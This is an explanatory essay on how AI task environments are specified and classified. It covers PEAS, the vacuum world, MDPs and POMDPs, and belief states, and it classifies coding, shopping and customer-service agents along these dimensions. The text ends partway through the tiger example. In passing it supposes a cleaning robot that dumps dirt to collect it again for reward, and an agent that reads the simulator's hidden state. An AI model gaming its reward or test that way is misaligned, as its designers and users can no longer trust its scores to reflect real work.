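# Task environments: how they are specified and what makes them difficult

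## What is a task environment, and how is it specified?

In artificial intelligence, a task environment is the complete problem that an agent has to solve. It includes the standard of success, the world in which the agent acts, and the agent's means of acting and sensing. An agent is anything that perceives its surroundings through sensors and acts on them through actuators, such as a robot, a person, or a program that reads files and sends network packets. The term comes from the psychology of problem solving, but its standard modern treatment is in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. In *Intelligent Agents*, the second chapter of the third edition, they describe task environments as the "problems" to which rational agents are the "solutions", and they tell designers to specify the problem as fully as possible first.

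They also make the stronger claim that a few properties of the task environment, such as how much of it the agent can see and whether it changes while the agent deliberates, "determine, to a large extent" which agent design is appropriate. Assessing that claim requires knowing what a task environment is, which is less obvious than it looks because the same room can be two different task environments for two different machines.

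A percept is what the agent's sensors deliver at one moment, and a percept sequence is everything they have delivered so far. The state is everything about the environment at one moment that affects what happens next. Percept and state often differ. For example, a car hidden from a driver by a lorry is part of the state of the road but not of the driver's percept. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation the agent may find itself in. Russell and Norvig's version, the agent function, assigns an action to every possible percept sequence. In principle a designer could write this function out as a table, but in the first edition of the chapter *Intelligent Agents*, Russell and Norvig (1995) estimate that the table for chess would have about 35<sup>100</sup> entries. Designers therefore write short programs that produce the right actions instead.

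### The four parts, with a taxi as the example

The acronym PEAS stands for performance measure, environment, actuators and sensors. Russell and Norvig's main illustration is an automated taxi.

The performance measure is the external standard for scoring what the agent brings about. For the taxi, *Intelligent Agents* lists many goals: reaching the right destination, using little fuel, causing little wear, keeping the trip short and cheap, obeying traffic law, not disturbing other drivers, keeping passengers safe and comfortable, and making a profit. Russell and Norvig point out that some of these goals conflict, but the list does not specify how to trade them off, such as how many minutes of delay a given reduction in accident risk is worth.

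The taxi's environment includes roads from rural lanes to twelve-lane freeways, with other traffic, pedestrians, stray animals, police cars, puddles and potholes. The designer also chooses how broad the environment is. The taxi might work only in Southern California, where snow is rare, or also in Alaska. It might always drive on the right, or it might also have to drive on the left in Britain and Japan. Restricting the environment makes the design problem easier.

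The actuators are the steering, accelerator, brake, signal and horn, plus a display or a voice synthesizer for talking to passengers. The sensors include cameras, sonar, a speedometer, satellite positioning, an accelerometer, engine sensors and a keyboard or microphone for the passenger to name a destination.

An agent's sensors and actuators are part of the problem statement, not just the solution, because the right behaviour depends on what the agent can perceive and do. Russell and Norvig define a rational agent as one that, for each percept sequence, chooses the action it can expect to score best, given that evidence and whatever knowledge its designer built in. In their example, a man crosses an empty street in Paris to greet a friend and is killed by a cargo door that falls off an airliner overhead. He acted rationally. A pedestrian with radar for falling doors would have done better,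 but Russell and Norvig deny that he would have been more rational, because an agent is judged only on what it could perceive and do.

Whether the environment is physical matters much less. A robot that inspects parts on a conveyor belt can rely on constant lighting and familiar parts, and it has only two actions, accept or reject. A program that runs a news website has to process natural language, learn what its readers and advertisers want, and change its plans when a news source goes down. Running the website is by far the harder problem, although the site exists only on computers.

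### Why the score depends on states of the environment

An agent's actions take the environment through a sequence of states, and the performance measure scores that sequence. Russell and Norvig insist on scoring states of the environment, not the agent, because an agent judged by its own opinion of its performance could reach perfection by deluding itself. They compare this to sour grapes, the human habit of deciding after a failure that one never wanted the prize. In the 1995 chapter, they add that some agents could not answer if asked how well they had done.

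They also advise basing the measure on what one wants in the environment, not on how one imagines the agent should behave. A cleaning robot, for example, should earn points for a clean floor. Rewarding it for the dirt it collects is safe only if it cannot put dirt back, since otherwise it can dump its load and clean it up again. An exercise in the 1995 chapter awards 100 points for each piece of dirt vacuumed up. This is safe there because the robot's five actions (go forward, turn left, turn right, suck, turn off) do not include dumping dirt. A performance measure that is sound with one set of actuators can be unsound with another, so the four parts of PEAS need to be checked together.

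The period of assessment matters too. A measure that covered only the first hour of a shift would favour machines that start fast and then stop working.

### The two-square vacuum world

Russell and Norvig's smallest example has two squares, A and B, each clean or dirty. The agent perceives which square it occupies and whether that square is dirty. It can move left, move right or suck. Sucking always cleans the current square, clean squares stay clean, and a move towards a wall leaves the agent where it is. The designer knows the layout in advance, but not where the dirt is or where the agent starts. The agent earns one point per clean square after each of 1,000 steps.

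The simplest plausible program sucks if the current square is dirty and otherwise moves to the other square. It is a simple reflex agent, meaning that it looks only at the current percept and remembers nothing. *Intelligent Agents* claims that it is rational here and leaves the proof as an exercise. If both squares start dirty, any agent must suck, move and suck again, so it cannot have one clean square before step 1 or two before step 3. The reflex agent meets both limits. With points counted after each action, it earns 1, 1, and then 2 at every later step, for a total of 1,998. If only the other square is dirty, the earliest possible finish is step 2, which the reflex agent also achieves, for 1,999. In the remaining cases it scores the maximum of 2,000. It therefore does as well as an agent that could see the whole floor, whatever the dirt pattern, so no alternative has a higher expected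 score.

Next, change one line of the specification and subtract a point for every move. The reflex agent does not know when to stop. Once the floor is clean it shuttles between A and B, earning 2 points for the squares and losing 1 for the move, a net 1 point per step. An agent that stands still on the same clean floor earns 2. Starting from two dirty squares, the shuttling agent finishes with 1,000 points, while an agent that cleans both squares and then stops finishes with 1,997. (Standing still does not even require a separate "do nothing" action: sucking at a clean square serves just as well, since only moves cost anything.)

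The program is the same in both cases, and so is the floor. What has changed is the standard, and with it the kind of program that can meet the standard. To stop at the right time, the agent has to know that the other square is clean, and its sensor reports only the square beneath it. It therefore has to remember whether it has been there. Other changes have other consequences:

- With a sensor that reports both squares, the agent needs no memory even under the penalty. A reflex rule that idles when it perceives two clean squares is enough.
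- If clean squares can become dirty again, an agent that stops for good is wrong, and a rational one goes back to check from time to time.
- If the layout is unknown, the agent has to explore before it can clean efficiently.

It makes little sense, then, to ask whether a program is a good vacuum cleaner before somebody has filled in all four parts.

### Environment classes and generators

Designers rarely care about a single starting position, so they average an agent's performance over an environment class, which is a set of environments with their likelihoods. An agent is rational for a class if it maximizes this average. An environment generator draws environments from the class. For the taxi, Russell and Norvig would run many simulations with different traffic, lighting and weather. In their 1995 example, a chess program tuned against one opponent could exploit that opponent's weaknesses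 and still play poorly in general.

The vacuum world has eight starting situations, with four dirt patterns for each of the agent's two possible positions. If the generator makes them equally likely, the reflex agent averages 1,999.25 points without the move penalty and 1,000.25 with it. An agent that visits each square once, cleans what it finds and then stops averages 1,998.25 with the penalty.

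The likelihoods are also part of the problem. Suppose, with the penalty in force, that the agent begins on a clean square. Checking the other square loses 1 point if that square is clean and gains 998 points if it is dirty, so checking raises the expected score as long as the chance of dirt is above 1 in 999. Below that, the rational agent never moves. A tester who generates one kind of floor and a customer who owns another may therefore disagree about which machine is better, and each may be right about their own floors. Generators for larger problems can still be simple. In another of the 1995 exercises, the room is a rectangle whose sides vary at random between 8 and 15 squares, and each square has a 5% chance of dirt.

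To measure an agent's average performance, one runs it in a simulator, which repeatedly gives it a percept, receives an action, updates the state and adds to the score. A programmer who writes both the simulator and the agent has access to the complete state, but Russell and Norvig strongly warn against letting the agent read it directly. An agent that does so is solving a different task environment from the one specified, so its average score doesn't measure performance in the original.

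### The formal version

PEAS is an informal checklist. The mathematical counterpart in most later work is the Markov decision process, or MDP, a model of sequential choice in which the agent can see the state. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a starting state, and transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$, which give the chance of arriving in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that these chances depend on the current state and action alone, and not on how the agent got there. A reward function $r(s, a, s')$ attaches a number to each transition. In Van Roy (2024), in *Foundations for Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture notes, the agent's aim is to maximize the expected discounted return,

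$$E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R_{t+1}\right],$$

where $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at time $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less.

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is an MDP in which the agent observes the state only indirectly. It adds a set of possible observations and the probability of each observation given the action and the resulting state, and it usually replaces the known starting state with a distribution over possible ones. The policy chooses actions based on the history of actions and observations, or on a belief state, which is a probability distribution over the states the agent may be in.

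| Part of PEAS | Counterpart in the formal model | What the designer now has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Performance measure | Rewards, with a discount factor or a fixed lifetime | How much of one good is worth how much of another, and how much later steps count |
| Environment | States, transition probabilities, starting state | What belongs in the state, and how likely each outcome is |
| Actuators | Actions | Exactly which choices exist at each step |
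| Sensors | Observations and their probabilities (POMDP); in an MDP the agent sees the state | Which states look alike, and how often a sensor errs |

The vacuum world with the move penalty has eight states and three actions, and every transition probability is 0 or 1. The reward is the number of clean squares after the action, minus 1 for a move. The agent has only four possible observations, so each one corresponds to two states. For example, the agent observes "in A, and A is clean" both in a state where it should stop and in one where it should go and clean B. A rule that chooses actions from the current observation alone can't be right in both states, which makes the earlier argument for memory exact.

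A designer who writes down a reward has to make choices that a phrase like "clean floor" leaves open. One machine can do a mediocre job all day while another cleans energetically and takes long breaks, and if both reach the same average cleanliness, a plain sum of clean squares gives them the same score. To discourage long breaks, the designer has to penalize them, and because the reward depends only on the current transition, the state must then include how long the current break has lasted. A fixed lifetime also adds to the state. With one step left, there is no point in going to look at the other square, so the right action depends on the number of steps left, and the state must include that number.

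In Van Roy's notes, an environment consists of three things: the possible actions, the possible observations, and the probability of each next observation given the whole history and the latest action. The agent's designer then chooses a summary of the history to serve as the state. Any environment becomes an MDP if the summary is the entire history, though the set of states then grows without limit. Van Roy defines rewards on this summary because recomputing them from a growing history at every step is impractical. That is a sensible engineering decision, but it is in tension with Russell and Norvig's rule about scoring the environment. A reward computed from the agent's record of the world agrees with a score on the world only to the extent that the record is accurate, which the formalism does not guarantee.

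### Where the term comes from

In the article *Human Problem Solving*, which previewed their 1972 book of the same name, Simon and Newell distinguished the task environment (the task as an experimenter would describe it) from the problem space (the solver's own representation of the task). They proposed that the structure of the task environment determines the possible structures of the problem space, and that the problem space determines which programs can solve the problem. Their argument was that, insofar as a system is adaptive, its behaviour follows the demands of the task, and its internal limits show only when the task strains them. Russell and Norvig's claim about properties and agent design is similar.

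Their task environment depends on the task as well as the physical surroundings. The surroundings contain endless detail, and Gray, Neth and Schoelles (2006), in *The Functional Task Environment*, quote the 1972 book's remark that it is the task that "allows an environment to be delimited". Kirsh (2008), in *Problem Solving and Situated Cognition*, points out that chess is the same task whether the pieces are wood or silver. He adds that the agent's body matters too, since a four-legged animal, a two-legged one and a snake face different task environments at the same obstacle. Similarly, Van Roy points out that replacing a monochrome camera with a colour one changes the formal environment, even if nothing in the room has moved.

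Agre and Horswill, in *Lifeworld Analysis*, objected that Newell and Simon's notion of a task environment blurs the line between agent and environment, because it includes only those differences in the world that matter to an agent with particular representations, actions and goals. PEAS partly answers this objection by listing the environment separately from the agent's actuators and sensors. Kirsh argued that much of the difficulty of everyday problems lies in deciding what is relevant and what counts as a move. Similarly, for someone reading a shopping-mall map with no "you are here" mark, working out where they are standing is harder than finding a route. PEAS does not address this difficulty, because a person has already made those decisions by the time a PEAS description exists.

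PEAS replaced an earlier acronym, PAGE (percepts, actions, goals, environment), which Russell and Norvig used in 1995. The taxi's entry under goals was "safe, fast, legal, comfortable trip, maximize profits", which later became its entry under performance measure. A footnote explained that the goals need not be represented inside the agent and only describe the measure by which others will judge the design. The term "performance measure" makes that footnote unnecessary. Sensors also replaced percepts, and actuators replaced actions, so the specification lists the agent's equipment instead of its inputs and outputs. The list of environment properties grew from five in the first edition to seven in the third, with the addition of whether other agents are present and whether the environment's rules are known.

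## How is a real task classified along the dimensions?

To classify a task, one asks seven questions about its PEAS description. Russell and Norvig phrase them as pairs of opposites (static or dynamic, discrete or continuous, and so on) and call their definitions informal. Some pairs have a middle case, and an answer can change when someone redefines what the task includes.

### The seven questions

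An environment is fully observable if the agent's sensors give it access to the complete state at all times, and partially observable otherwise. *Intelligent Agents* counts an environment as effectively fully observable if the sensors detect everything relevant to the choice of action, and relevance depends on the performance measure. For instance, the vacuum agent's one-square sensor is enough when moves carry no penalty, but not when each move loses a point. Sensors can fall short because they are noisy or because parts of the state never reach them, as when a taxi's cameras can't show what other drivers are thinking. If the agent has no sensors at all, the environment is unobservable, but the agent may still succeed. A blind vacuum agent that moves left, sucks, moves right and sucks again has cleaned both squares, wherever it began.

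An environment is deterministic if the current state and the agent's action completely determine the next state. If they determine only the probabilities of the possible next states, the environment is stochastic. A nondeterministic description lists the possible outcomes without giving their probabilities. In the fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Norvig illustrate the difference between stochastic and nondeterministic with two weather forecasts, one giving a 25% chance of rain and the other a chance of rain with no figure. Without probabilities, there is no expected score to maximize, so a nondeterministic description usually comes with the requirement that the agent succeed whatever happens.

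Under this definition, uncertainty that comes only from other agents' choices does not make an environment stochastic, so chess is deterministic even though neither player can predict the other. A deterministic environment can still look stochastic to an agent that sees only part of it. *Intelligent Agents* (1995) gives the example of poker, which is deterministic for an agent that can keep track of the order of the cards in the deck and nondeterministic for one that cannot. Nobody can keep track of every unobserved detail of a real situation, so Russell and Norvig treat most of them as stochastic for practical purposes.

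In an episodic environment, the agent receives one percept and performs one action in each episode, and the next episode does not depend on its earlier actions. Spotting defective parts on an assembly line is episodic because a robot's decision about one part does not affect whether the next is defective. An environment is sequential if the current action can affect later choices, as in chess or driving.

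An environment is dynamic if it can change while the agent is deliberating, and static otherwise. A crossword is static, while driving in traffic is dynamic. An agent in traffic that has not yet chosen an action has in effect chosen to do nothing. An environment is semidynamic if it stays the same while the agent deliberates but the agent's score falls, as in chess with a clock.

The distinction between discrete and continuous applies to the state, time, percepts and actions, though the 1995 definition covered only percepts and actions. Chess without a clock is discrete in all these respects. A taxi's speed, position and steering angles vary smoothly over continuous time. The line is partly a convention. Images from a digital camera consist of discrete pixel values, and Russell and Norvig conceded in 1995 that even taxi driving is discrete at a fine enough grain. They added that any sensible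 program would work at a coarser level, where driving is continuous.

What hangs on this distinction is mostly the choice of algorithm. With a short list of actions, a program can estimate the value of each and pick the best. Luo, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Digital Agents*, a study of the environments used in reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), point out that no program can list the values of a continuum of actions. Programs for robot control therefore output an action directly, typically as the mean and variance of a probability distribution. Discrete does not mean small, though. Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a grid, has

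$$n \times \frac{n!}{b!\,(n-b)!}$$

states when there are $n$ free squares and $b$ boxes, which comes to over 200 trillion for an 8-by-8 grid with a dozen boxes. Luo and colleagues put the number of possible actions in the strategy game StarCraft II at about 10<sup>26</sup>, so a program cannot score those one at a time either.

Counting the agents takes more judgement, because a taxi could treat another vehicle as an agent or as an object that obeys the laws of physics, like a wave on a beach. Russell and Norvig's test is whether the best description of the other entity's behaviour is that it maximizes a performance measure whose value depends on what this agent does. A set of lecture slides for the textbook, also titled *Intelligent Agents*, includes thermostats among its examples of agents, but a vacuum robot doesn't need to treat a thermostat as one, because nothing the robot does affects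 how well the thermostat keeps the temperature. The words "best description" matter because Russell and Norvig regard agency as a tool for analysing systems, not as an absolute division of the world into agents and non-agents. They remark that one could describe a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display a 4, but that this would hardly help anyone understand it. When there are other agents, the environment may be competitive, cooperative or a mixture. Driving is a mixture, because all drivers gain by avoiding collisions but only one car can take a parking space.

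Strictly, "known" and "unknown" describe the agent's or its designer's knowledge of the rules, not the environment itself. The rules specify the outcome of every action, or the probabilities of its outcomes. Knowing them is separate from observability. A solitaire player knows the rules but cannot see the face-down cards, while a new video game may show the whole state on screen to a player who doesn't know what the buttons do. In the fourth edition, Russell and Norvig add that the performance measure can also be unknown. A taxi driver usually can't tell whether a new passenger prefers a fast ride or a leisurely one, and has to learn this from the passenger. They take this to suggest that any task environment with an unknown performance measure is multi-agent, because the agent learns what success is by interacting with a person.

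### The example tables of 1995 and 2010

The first edition had ten example tasks and five properties. Its authors wrote "accessible" where they now write "observable", and "nonepisodic" where they now write "sequential". The 2010 table gained a column for the number of agents but none for known or unknown, for the reason just given. Merged, and in the 2010 wording, the two tables look like this:

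| Task | Observable | Agents | Deterministic | Episodic | Static | Discrete | Edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossword puzzle | Fully | Single | Deterministic | Sequential | Static | Discrete | 2010 only |
| Chess without a clock | Fully | (no column) | Deterministic | Sequential | Static | Discrete | 1995 only |
| Chess with a clock | Fully | Multi | Deterministic | Sequential | Semi | Discrete | Both |
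| Poker | Partially | Multi | Stochastic | Sequential | Static | Discrete | Both |
| Backgammon | Fully | Multi | Stochastic | Sequential | Static | Discrete | Both |
| Taxi driving | Partially | Multi | Stochastic | Sequential | Dynamic | Continuous | Both |
| Medical diagnosis | Partially | Single | Stochastic | Sequential | Dynamic | Continuous | Both |
| Satellite image analysis | Fully | Single | Deterministic | Episodic | Semi | Continuous | Both |
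| Part-picking robot | Partially | Single | Stochastic | Episodic | Dynamic | Continuous | Both |
| Refinery controller | Partially | Single | Stochastic | Sequential | Dynamic | Continuous | Both |
| Interactive English tutor | Partially | Multi | Stochastic | Sequential | Dynamic | Discrete | Both |

The classifications changed very little between the two editions. The nine tasks that appear in both have the same answers in the five shared columns. The crossword replaced chess without a clock, but the two have identical answers in those columns, so the swap only added a single-agent puzzle. Taxi driving, medical diagnosis and refinery control all had the same answers in 1995. The new column separates taxi driving from the other two, which still share the same answers.

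The answers can be disputed, even though the tables are stable. The lecture slides classify solitaire as observable, but the 2010 chapter uses it as an example of a game with hidden cards. The slides also classify backgammon as semidynamic, while both tables classify it as static.

The fourth edition keeps the seven properties but returns to the 1995 use of "nondeterministic" as the opposite of "deterministic". Russell and Norvig reserve "stochastic" for a model with explicit probabilities. Backgammon is therefore nondeterministic because of its dice, and a model of the game that includes the odds of each roll is stochastic. The unknown performance measure is a more substantial addition because it can also change a task's entry in the agents column.

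### Why the answers depend on how the task is drawn

In all three of these editions, Russell and Norvig warn that the answers are not fixed. Their best example is medical diagnosis. If the task is to name a disease from a list of symptoms, it is episodic, because the program receives one percept, gives one verdict and moves on to the next patient. If the program can also propose tests and follow the patient through treatment, the task is sequential, because a test ordered today affects what information the program has tomorrow. The table lists the task as sequential, which fits the system's PEAS entry, where the actuators include tests, treatments and referrals. Similarly, the task is single-agent because modelling the disease as an agent gains nothing, but a system that has to deal with uncooperative patients and sceptical staff does face other agents.

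The part-picking robot is a subtler case. It normally considers each part on its own, but Russell and Norvig argue that if a large batch of defective parts comes down the belt, the robot should notice that the distribution of defects has changed and treat later parts differently. The environment is still episodic under the strict definition, because the robot's actions don't influence which parts arrive. But the robot can no longer forget each part once it has dealt with it, as the label seemed to imply it could.

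"Episodic" also has a second meaning, which causes much confusion. In reinforcement learning, an episode is a whole run of dependent steps that ends in a reset. Luo and colleagues define a task partly by the distribution of states in which an episode begins and by a horizon or termination condition that ends it. A game of chess is one episode in this sense, but its moves are sequential in the textbook's sense. In a chess tournament, each game is an episode in both senses. Russell and Norvig describe the tournament as episodic at the level of games because the moves in one game mostly don't affect the next. A task that is episodic in the textbook's sense is a reinforcement-learning task whose episodes each last a single step.

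The textbook uses "episodic" inconsistently. Chapter 3 of the fourth edition, on search, describes its environments as episodic, but its running example is a drive across Romania to Bucharest in which each leg determines which roads are available next. That is sequential by the definition in Chapter 2. In Chapter 3, "episodic" presumably refers to the trip as a whole, so readers can't tell from the word alone whether actions have lasting effects.

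### Three present-day tasks

Consider three jobs for agents built on large language models.

- A coding agent repairs a fault in a software project. It works in a container, which is an isolated computing environment where it can run commands and edit files, and it succeeds if the project's tests pass at the end.
- A shopping agent buys a product for a user on a live website by reading pages, following links and filling in forms.
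- A customer-service agent chats with a retailer's customers, looks up their orders and can issue refunds. Its score rises with refunds that the retailer's policy allows and falls with those it forbids.

| Property | Coding agent | Shopping agent | Customer-service agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observable | Partially: each command shows a small part of the project | Partially: one page at a time, and a seller's reliability stays hidden | Partially: the order record may not show what really happened to the parcel |
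| Deterministic | Mostly: the same command on the same files gives the same result | Stochastic: pages fail to load and payments fail | Depends on whether the customer counts as an agent |
| Episodic | Sequential: edits persist | Sequential: spent money limits later purchases | Sequential: refunds and promises persist |
| Static | Static, or semidynamic under a time limit | Dynamic: prices and stock change | Dynamic: parcels move and customers give up |
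| Discrete | Discrete: text in, text out | Discrete if it picks links, continuous for practical purposes if it steers a pointer | Discrete: text and sums of money |
| Agents | Single | Single at fixed prices, multi in an auction | Multi: the customer wants something from the agent |
| Known | Mostly: the commands have manuals | Partly: the site's rules and the user's taste are unclear | Partly: the policy is given, customers' reactions are not |

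The observability row is the least controversial. Luo and colleagues class SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software faults, as partially observable because the agent cannot see the true state of a large code base directly and has to query it with searches and test scripts. They say the same of two web benchmarks, WebShop (a simulated shop) and WebArena (a set of realistic websites), where the agent sees only the current page and has to scroll and click to reveal the rest.

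Determinism is harder to judge. *Effect Uncertainty*, a section of a rival textbook, gives the example of a program that knows the state of a file system and may be able to predict exactly what deleting a file will do. This holds for the coding agent inside a sealed container, but a single test that depends on timing or a download makes the environment stochastic. Even in a sealed container, a test failure may look random to the agent when a dependency it has not yet read made the failure certain.

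For the customer-service agent, the agents row has to be filled in before the determinism row. The customer counts as an agent because they have a goal and their outcome depends on what the program does. Uncertainty from other agents' choices does not count against determinism, so the determinism row depends only on the database of orders and payments. The database behaves predictably most of the time, which makes the environment nearly deterministic. Treating the customer as part of the environment would make it stochastic, because nobody can predict the customer's replies, but the program's task would be equally difficult.

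The slides classify internet shopping as single-agent except for auctions. That seems right for a seller with a fixed list price, which does not respond to the shopper, but wrong for a seller that adjusts its price to what the shopper has been looking at. Other shoppers are a borderline case. They may want the last item in stock, just as other drivers want the last parking space, and then the agent's purchase affects how well they do. But if the agent sees only a falling stock count, a random process describes the other shoppers as well as a set of competing buyers does, and the test depends only on which description is best. When the agent does not know what the user would like, Russell and Norvig's remark about unknown performance measures applies, and by that reasoning the user counts as another agent, so even fixed-price shopping is multi-agent.

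The slides classify internet shopping as semidynamic, meaning that the environment stays the same while the agent deliberates, but the agent's score declines. But on a live site, an item can sell out while the agent is comparing reviews, which makes the environment dynamic. A simulated shop that changes only when the agent acts is static, or semidynamic if the agent loses points for being slow. The environments in which a program is tested and used may therefore belong in different rows of the table.

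All three tasks are sequential, but they differ in which lasting effects a reset can undo. Using a fresh container for each fault makes every repair a separate episode in the reinforcement-learning sense. A reset between customer conversations can't recover money the agent has already paid out. One conversation can also affect later ones, because a customer can come back, and word that the agent pays out easily could bring in more claims.

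The classification in the last row depends on what we choose to count as a rule. The coding agent may know what every command does in general but not what this project's build script will do. We can treat the script's behavior as an unknown rule, or treat the script as an unread file and classify the gap under partial observability.

### How other schemes divide the same ground

Luo and colleagues propose a more recent set of seven dimensions, based on 2,183 papers and a core of more than 200 environments. The dimensions are the number of agents, observability, the form of the actions, the form of the inputs (pixels, text, sensor readings or several at once), the reward, the application domain and the capabilities that a task demands, such as planning or memory. The first two match Russell and Norvig's. The third overlaps with their distinction between discrete and continuous but has a separate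 category for text, which suits the coding and customer-service agents better than "discrete" alone.

Luo and colleagues have no separate dimension for determinism, lasting effects, change during deliberation or knowledge of the rules. Leaving out lasting effects is understandable in a survey of reinforcement learning, since nearly everything in the field is sequential. But without a dimension for determinism, they put the opacity of a code base and the noise of a car's sensors under one heading, "Stochastic Noise & Systemic Opacity", even though a container's contents may be deterministic and merely unread. They also present SWE-bench and WebArena as single-agent MDPs when they count agents and as POMDPs when they discuss observability.

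The reward dimension covers features missing from Russell and Norvig's properties: whether rewards come often or only at the end, whether there is one objective or several in conflict, and whether a programmer wrote the reward or a model learned it from human judgements. For example, none of the textbook's seven questions covers the problem a coding agent faces when it receives one pass or fail after a hundred commands. The capability dimension is less useful here because it sorts tasks by what an agent needs to solve them, so nobody could use it to predict the right agent design without assuming part of the answer.

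*Agent Design Space*, another section of the rival textbook, divides uncertainty into that from sensing and that about the effects of actions, much as Russell and Norvig separate observability from determinism. But its dimensions describe agent designs, which can either assume there is no uncertainty or take it into account. On that view, the designer of a coding agent may treat a slightly unreliable test suite as deterministic and accept the occasional mistake.

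### The claim about agent design

In 1995 Russell and Norvig said only that different types of environment require "somewhat different agent programs". By 2010 they went further, saying that an environment's properties largely determine the appropriate agent design and which of the main families of techniques apply. The fourth edition keeps this wording.

Russell and Norvig use "designs" to mean four basic kinds of program. The first is the simple reflex agent, seen earlier in the vacuum world. A model-based agent keeps an internal record of what it cannot currently see. A goal-based agent considers where its actions will lead, and a utility-based agent compares outcomes by how good they are. Most of the support for the claim comes from the definitions of the dimensions, which include notes on what an easy environment lets the designer leave out. An agent in a fully observable environment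 needs no record of the unseen world. In an episodic environment it need not think ahead, and in a static one it need not keep watching while it decides. If the environment is fully observable, deterministic and known, the solution to a search problem is a fixed sequence of actions, which the agent can carry out without perceiving anything along the way. A partially observable or nondeterministic problem requires a plan that branches on what the agent perceives. Parts of the fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence* are organized on the same principle, with separate sections on search with nondeterministic actions, in partially observable environments and in unknown ones.

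These points make the claim plausible but don't establish it. Knowing what an agent can omit isn't enough to know how to build it, and at least one design choice depends on something outside the seven properties. Russell and Norvig prefer a utility-based agent to a goal-based one because success may be uncertain and because goals may conflict, as speed and safety do for the taxi. The determinism question covers uncertainty, but no column in the tables records conflict between goals, which is a feature of the performance measure.

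The 2010 table also offers a way to test whether the properties determine most of a program's design, because medical diagnosis and refinery control have the same answer in every column. If the properties do, a program that questions patients and a program that opens valves should share most of their design, and any differences must come from something the table leaves out.

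## What changes when the agent cannot see everything that matters?

Medical diagnosis and refinery control are both partially observable. A doctor can see a patient's fever but not the infection behind it. A gauge measures the pressure at one point in a pipe but doesn't detect a deposit forming further along. Two states that call for different actions can produce the same percept, which researchers call perceptual aliasing. A reflex agent has only one rule for each percept, so it will act wrongly in at least one of those states.

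### Acting without memory

In the vacuum world with the move penalty, the agent has this problem whenever it is on a clean square. How much it loses varies widely with its rule for clean squares. The table below gives each agent's score for 1,000 steps, averaged over the eight starting situations. Every agent sucks up the dirt when its square is dirty.

| What the agent does on a clean square | Average score |
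|---|---|
| Always moves | 1,000.25 |
| Always stays | 1,500 |
| Moves if it is in A, stays if it is in B | about 1,749 |
| Moves with a probability of 1 in 45, otherwise stays | about 1,955 |
| Remembers whether it has visited the other square | 1,998.25 |

Only the last agent has memory. The one that leaves A but not B uses the location sensor, and it does badly only when it starts in B with dirt in A. The random agent has no record of whether it has checked the other square, but over 1,000 steps it is almost certain to check it. After that, it is penalized for moving only about once every 45 steps. Moving at random with a low probability therefore gains most of the score that memory would.

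*Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) shows how much worse an agent can do when it cannot tell states apart. Its example has two states that look identical to the agent, and two actions. The correct action, which differs between the states, gives a reward of $R$ and moves the agent to the other state. The other action gives a reward of $-R$ and leaves the agent where it is.

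An agent that could see the state would collect $R$ at every step, for a discounted total of $R/(1-\gamma)$. An agent with no memory and no randomness has to choose the same action for ever, since it always perceives the same thing. At best it earns $R$ once, moves to the other state and then loses $R$ at every later step. The difference between the two totals is

$$\frac{2\gamma R}{1-\gamma},$$

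which has no upper limit as $R$ grows. (That is partly a matter of scale, since doubling $R$ doubles every total in the example.) With $R = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the agent that sees the state earns 10, the worst possible total is −10, and the best fixed rule earns −8. Confusing just two states has taken the agent from the best possible result to nearly the worst.

Tossing a fair coin at each step gives an expected payoff of 0, which beats −8. In an MDP some deterministic policy is always optimal, so a designer can ignore random ones. Singh and colleagues showed that this guarantee fails when states are hidden, and that the best random policy can beat the best fixed rule by an arbitrarily large margin. Randomness helps because it keeps the agent from getting stuck in a state where a fixed rule would always choose the wrong action. They compare this with competitive games in which the best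 strategy is random, with the opponent's unseen choice as the hidden state. A little memory works better still. An agent that alternates between the two actions loses $R$ at most once and then earns $R$ at every step, for a total of at least 8 in the numerical example. It must remember its last action, or at least whether the step is odd or even.

Hidden states also cause errors in algorithms for finding a good policy. Temporal-difference learning estimates the value of a situation from the next payoff plus the estimated value of the next situation. Singh and colleagues describe two observations that both lead, with no payoff, to the same third observation. The step after that reliably brings a payoff of 2 if the agent came from the first observation, but not if it came from the second. The simplest form of temporal-difference learning gives the first two observations the same value, because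 the next payoff and next observation are the same for both. If the task ends at a goal, averaging the payoffs of whole runs avoids this error.

These examples don't show what usually happens. According to *Learning Policies with External Memory*, memoryless policies do fairly well in many partially observable problems, although finding the best one is computationally intractable in general. The vacuum world and the two-state example have the same entry under observability, yet an agent that tosses a coin loses 2% of the attainable score in one and all of it in the other. A designer can learn from the entry that memory may help, but not how much.

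### Belief states and the tiger problem

For an agent with memory, a belief state can stand in for the whole history of percepts. Suppose the agent holds belief $b$, takes action $a$ and receives observation $o$. Its new probability for each state $s'$ is

$$b'(s') = \frac{P(o \mid s', a)\,\sum_{s} P(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)}{P(o \mid b, a)}.$$

The sum gives the probability of each state after the action, before the observation is taken into account. The factor in front of it gives more weight to states in which the observation was likely, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. The updated probabilities contain everything in the history that is relevant to the future, so the agent can discard the old percepts.

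A POMDP then becomes an MDP whose states are beliefs. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought this way of planning into artificial intelligence from operations research. Exact planning over beliefs is very hard, partly because even two hidden states give a continuum of possible beliefs.

A standard teaching example has a tiger behind one of two doors and a reward behind the other. The agent can open a door or listen. In *Partial Observability*, a set of course slides, an agent that listens hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85 and on the wrong side with probability 0.15. Suppose the agent loses 1 point for listening, gains 10 for opening the right door and loses 100 for opening the tiger's door.

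At the start the belief is 0.5 for each side, and opening a door is worth $0.5 \times 10 - 0.5 \times 100 = -45$. After one growl on the left, the agent believes with probability 0.85 that the tiger is there, and opening the right-hand door is worth $0.85 \times 10 - 0.15 \times 100 = -6.5$. The agent is probably right about the tiger and should still leave the doors shut. A second growl on the left raises the belief to

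$$\frac{0.85^2}{0.85^2 + 0.15^2} \approx 0.97,$$

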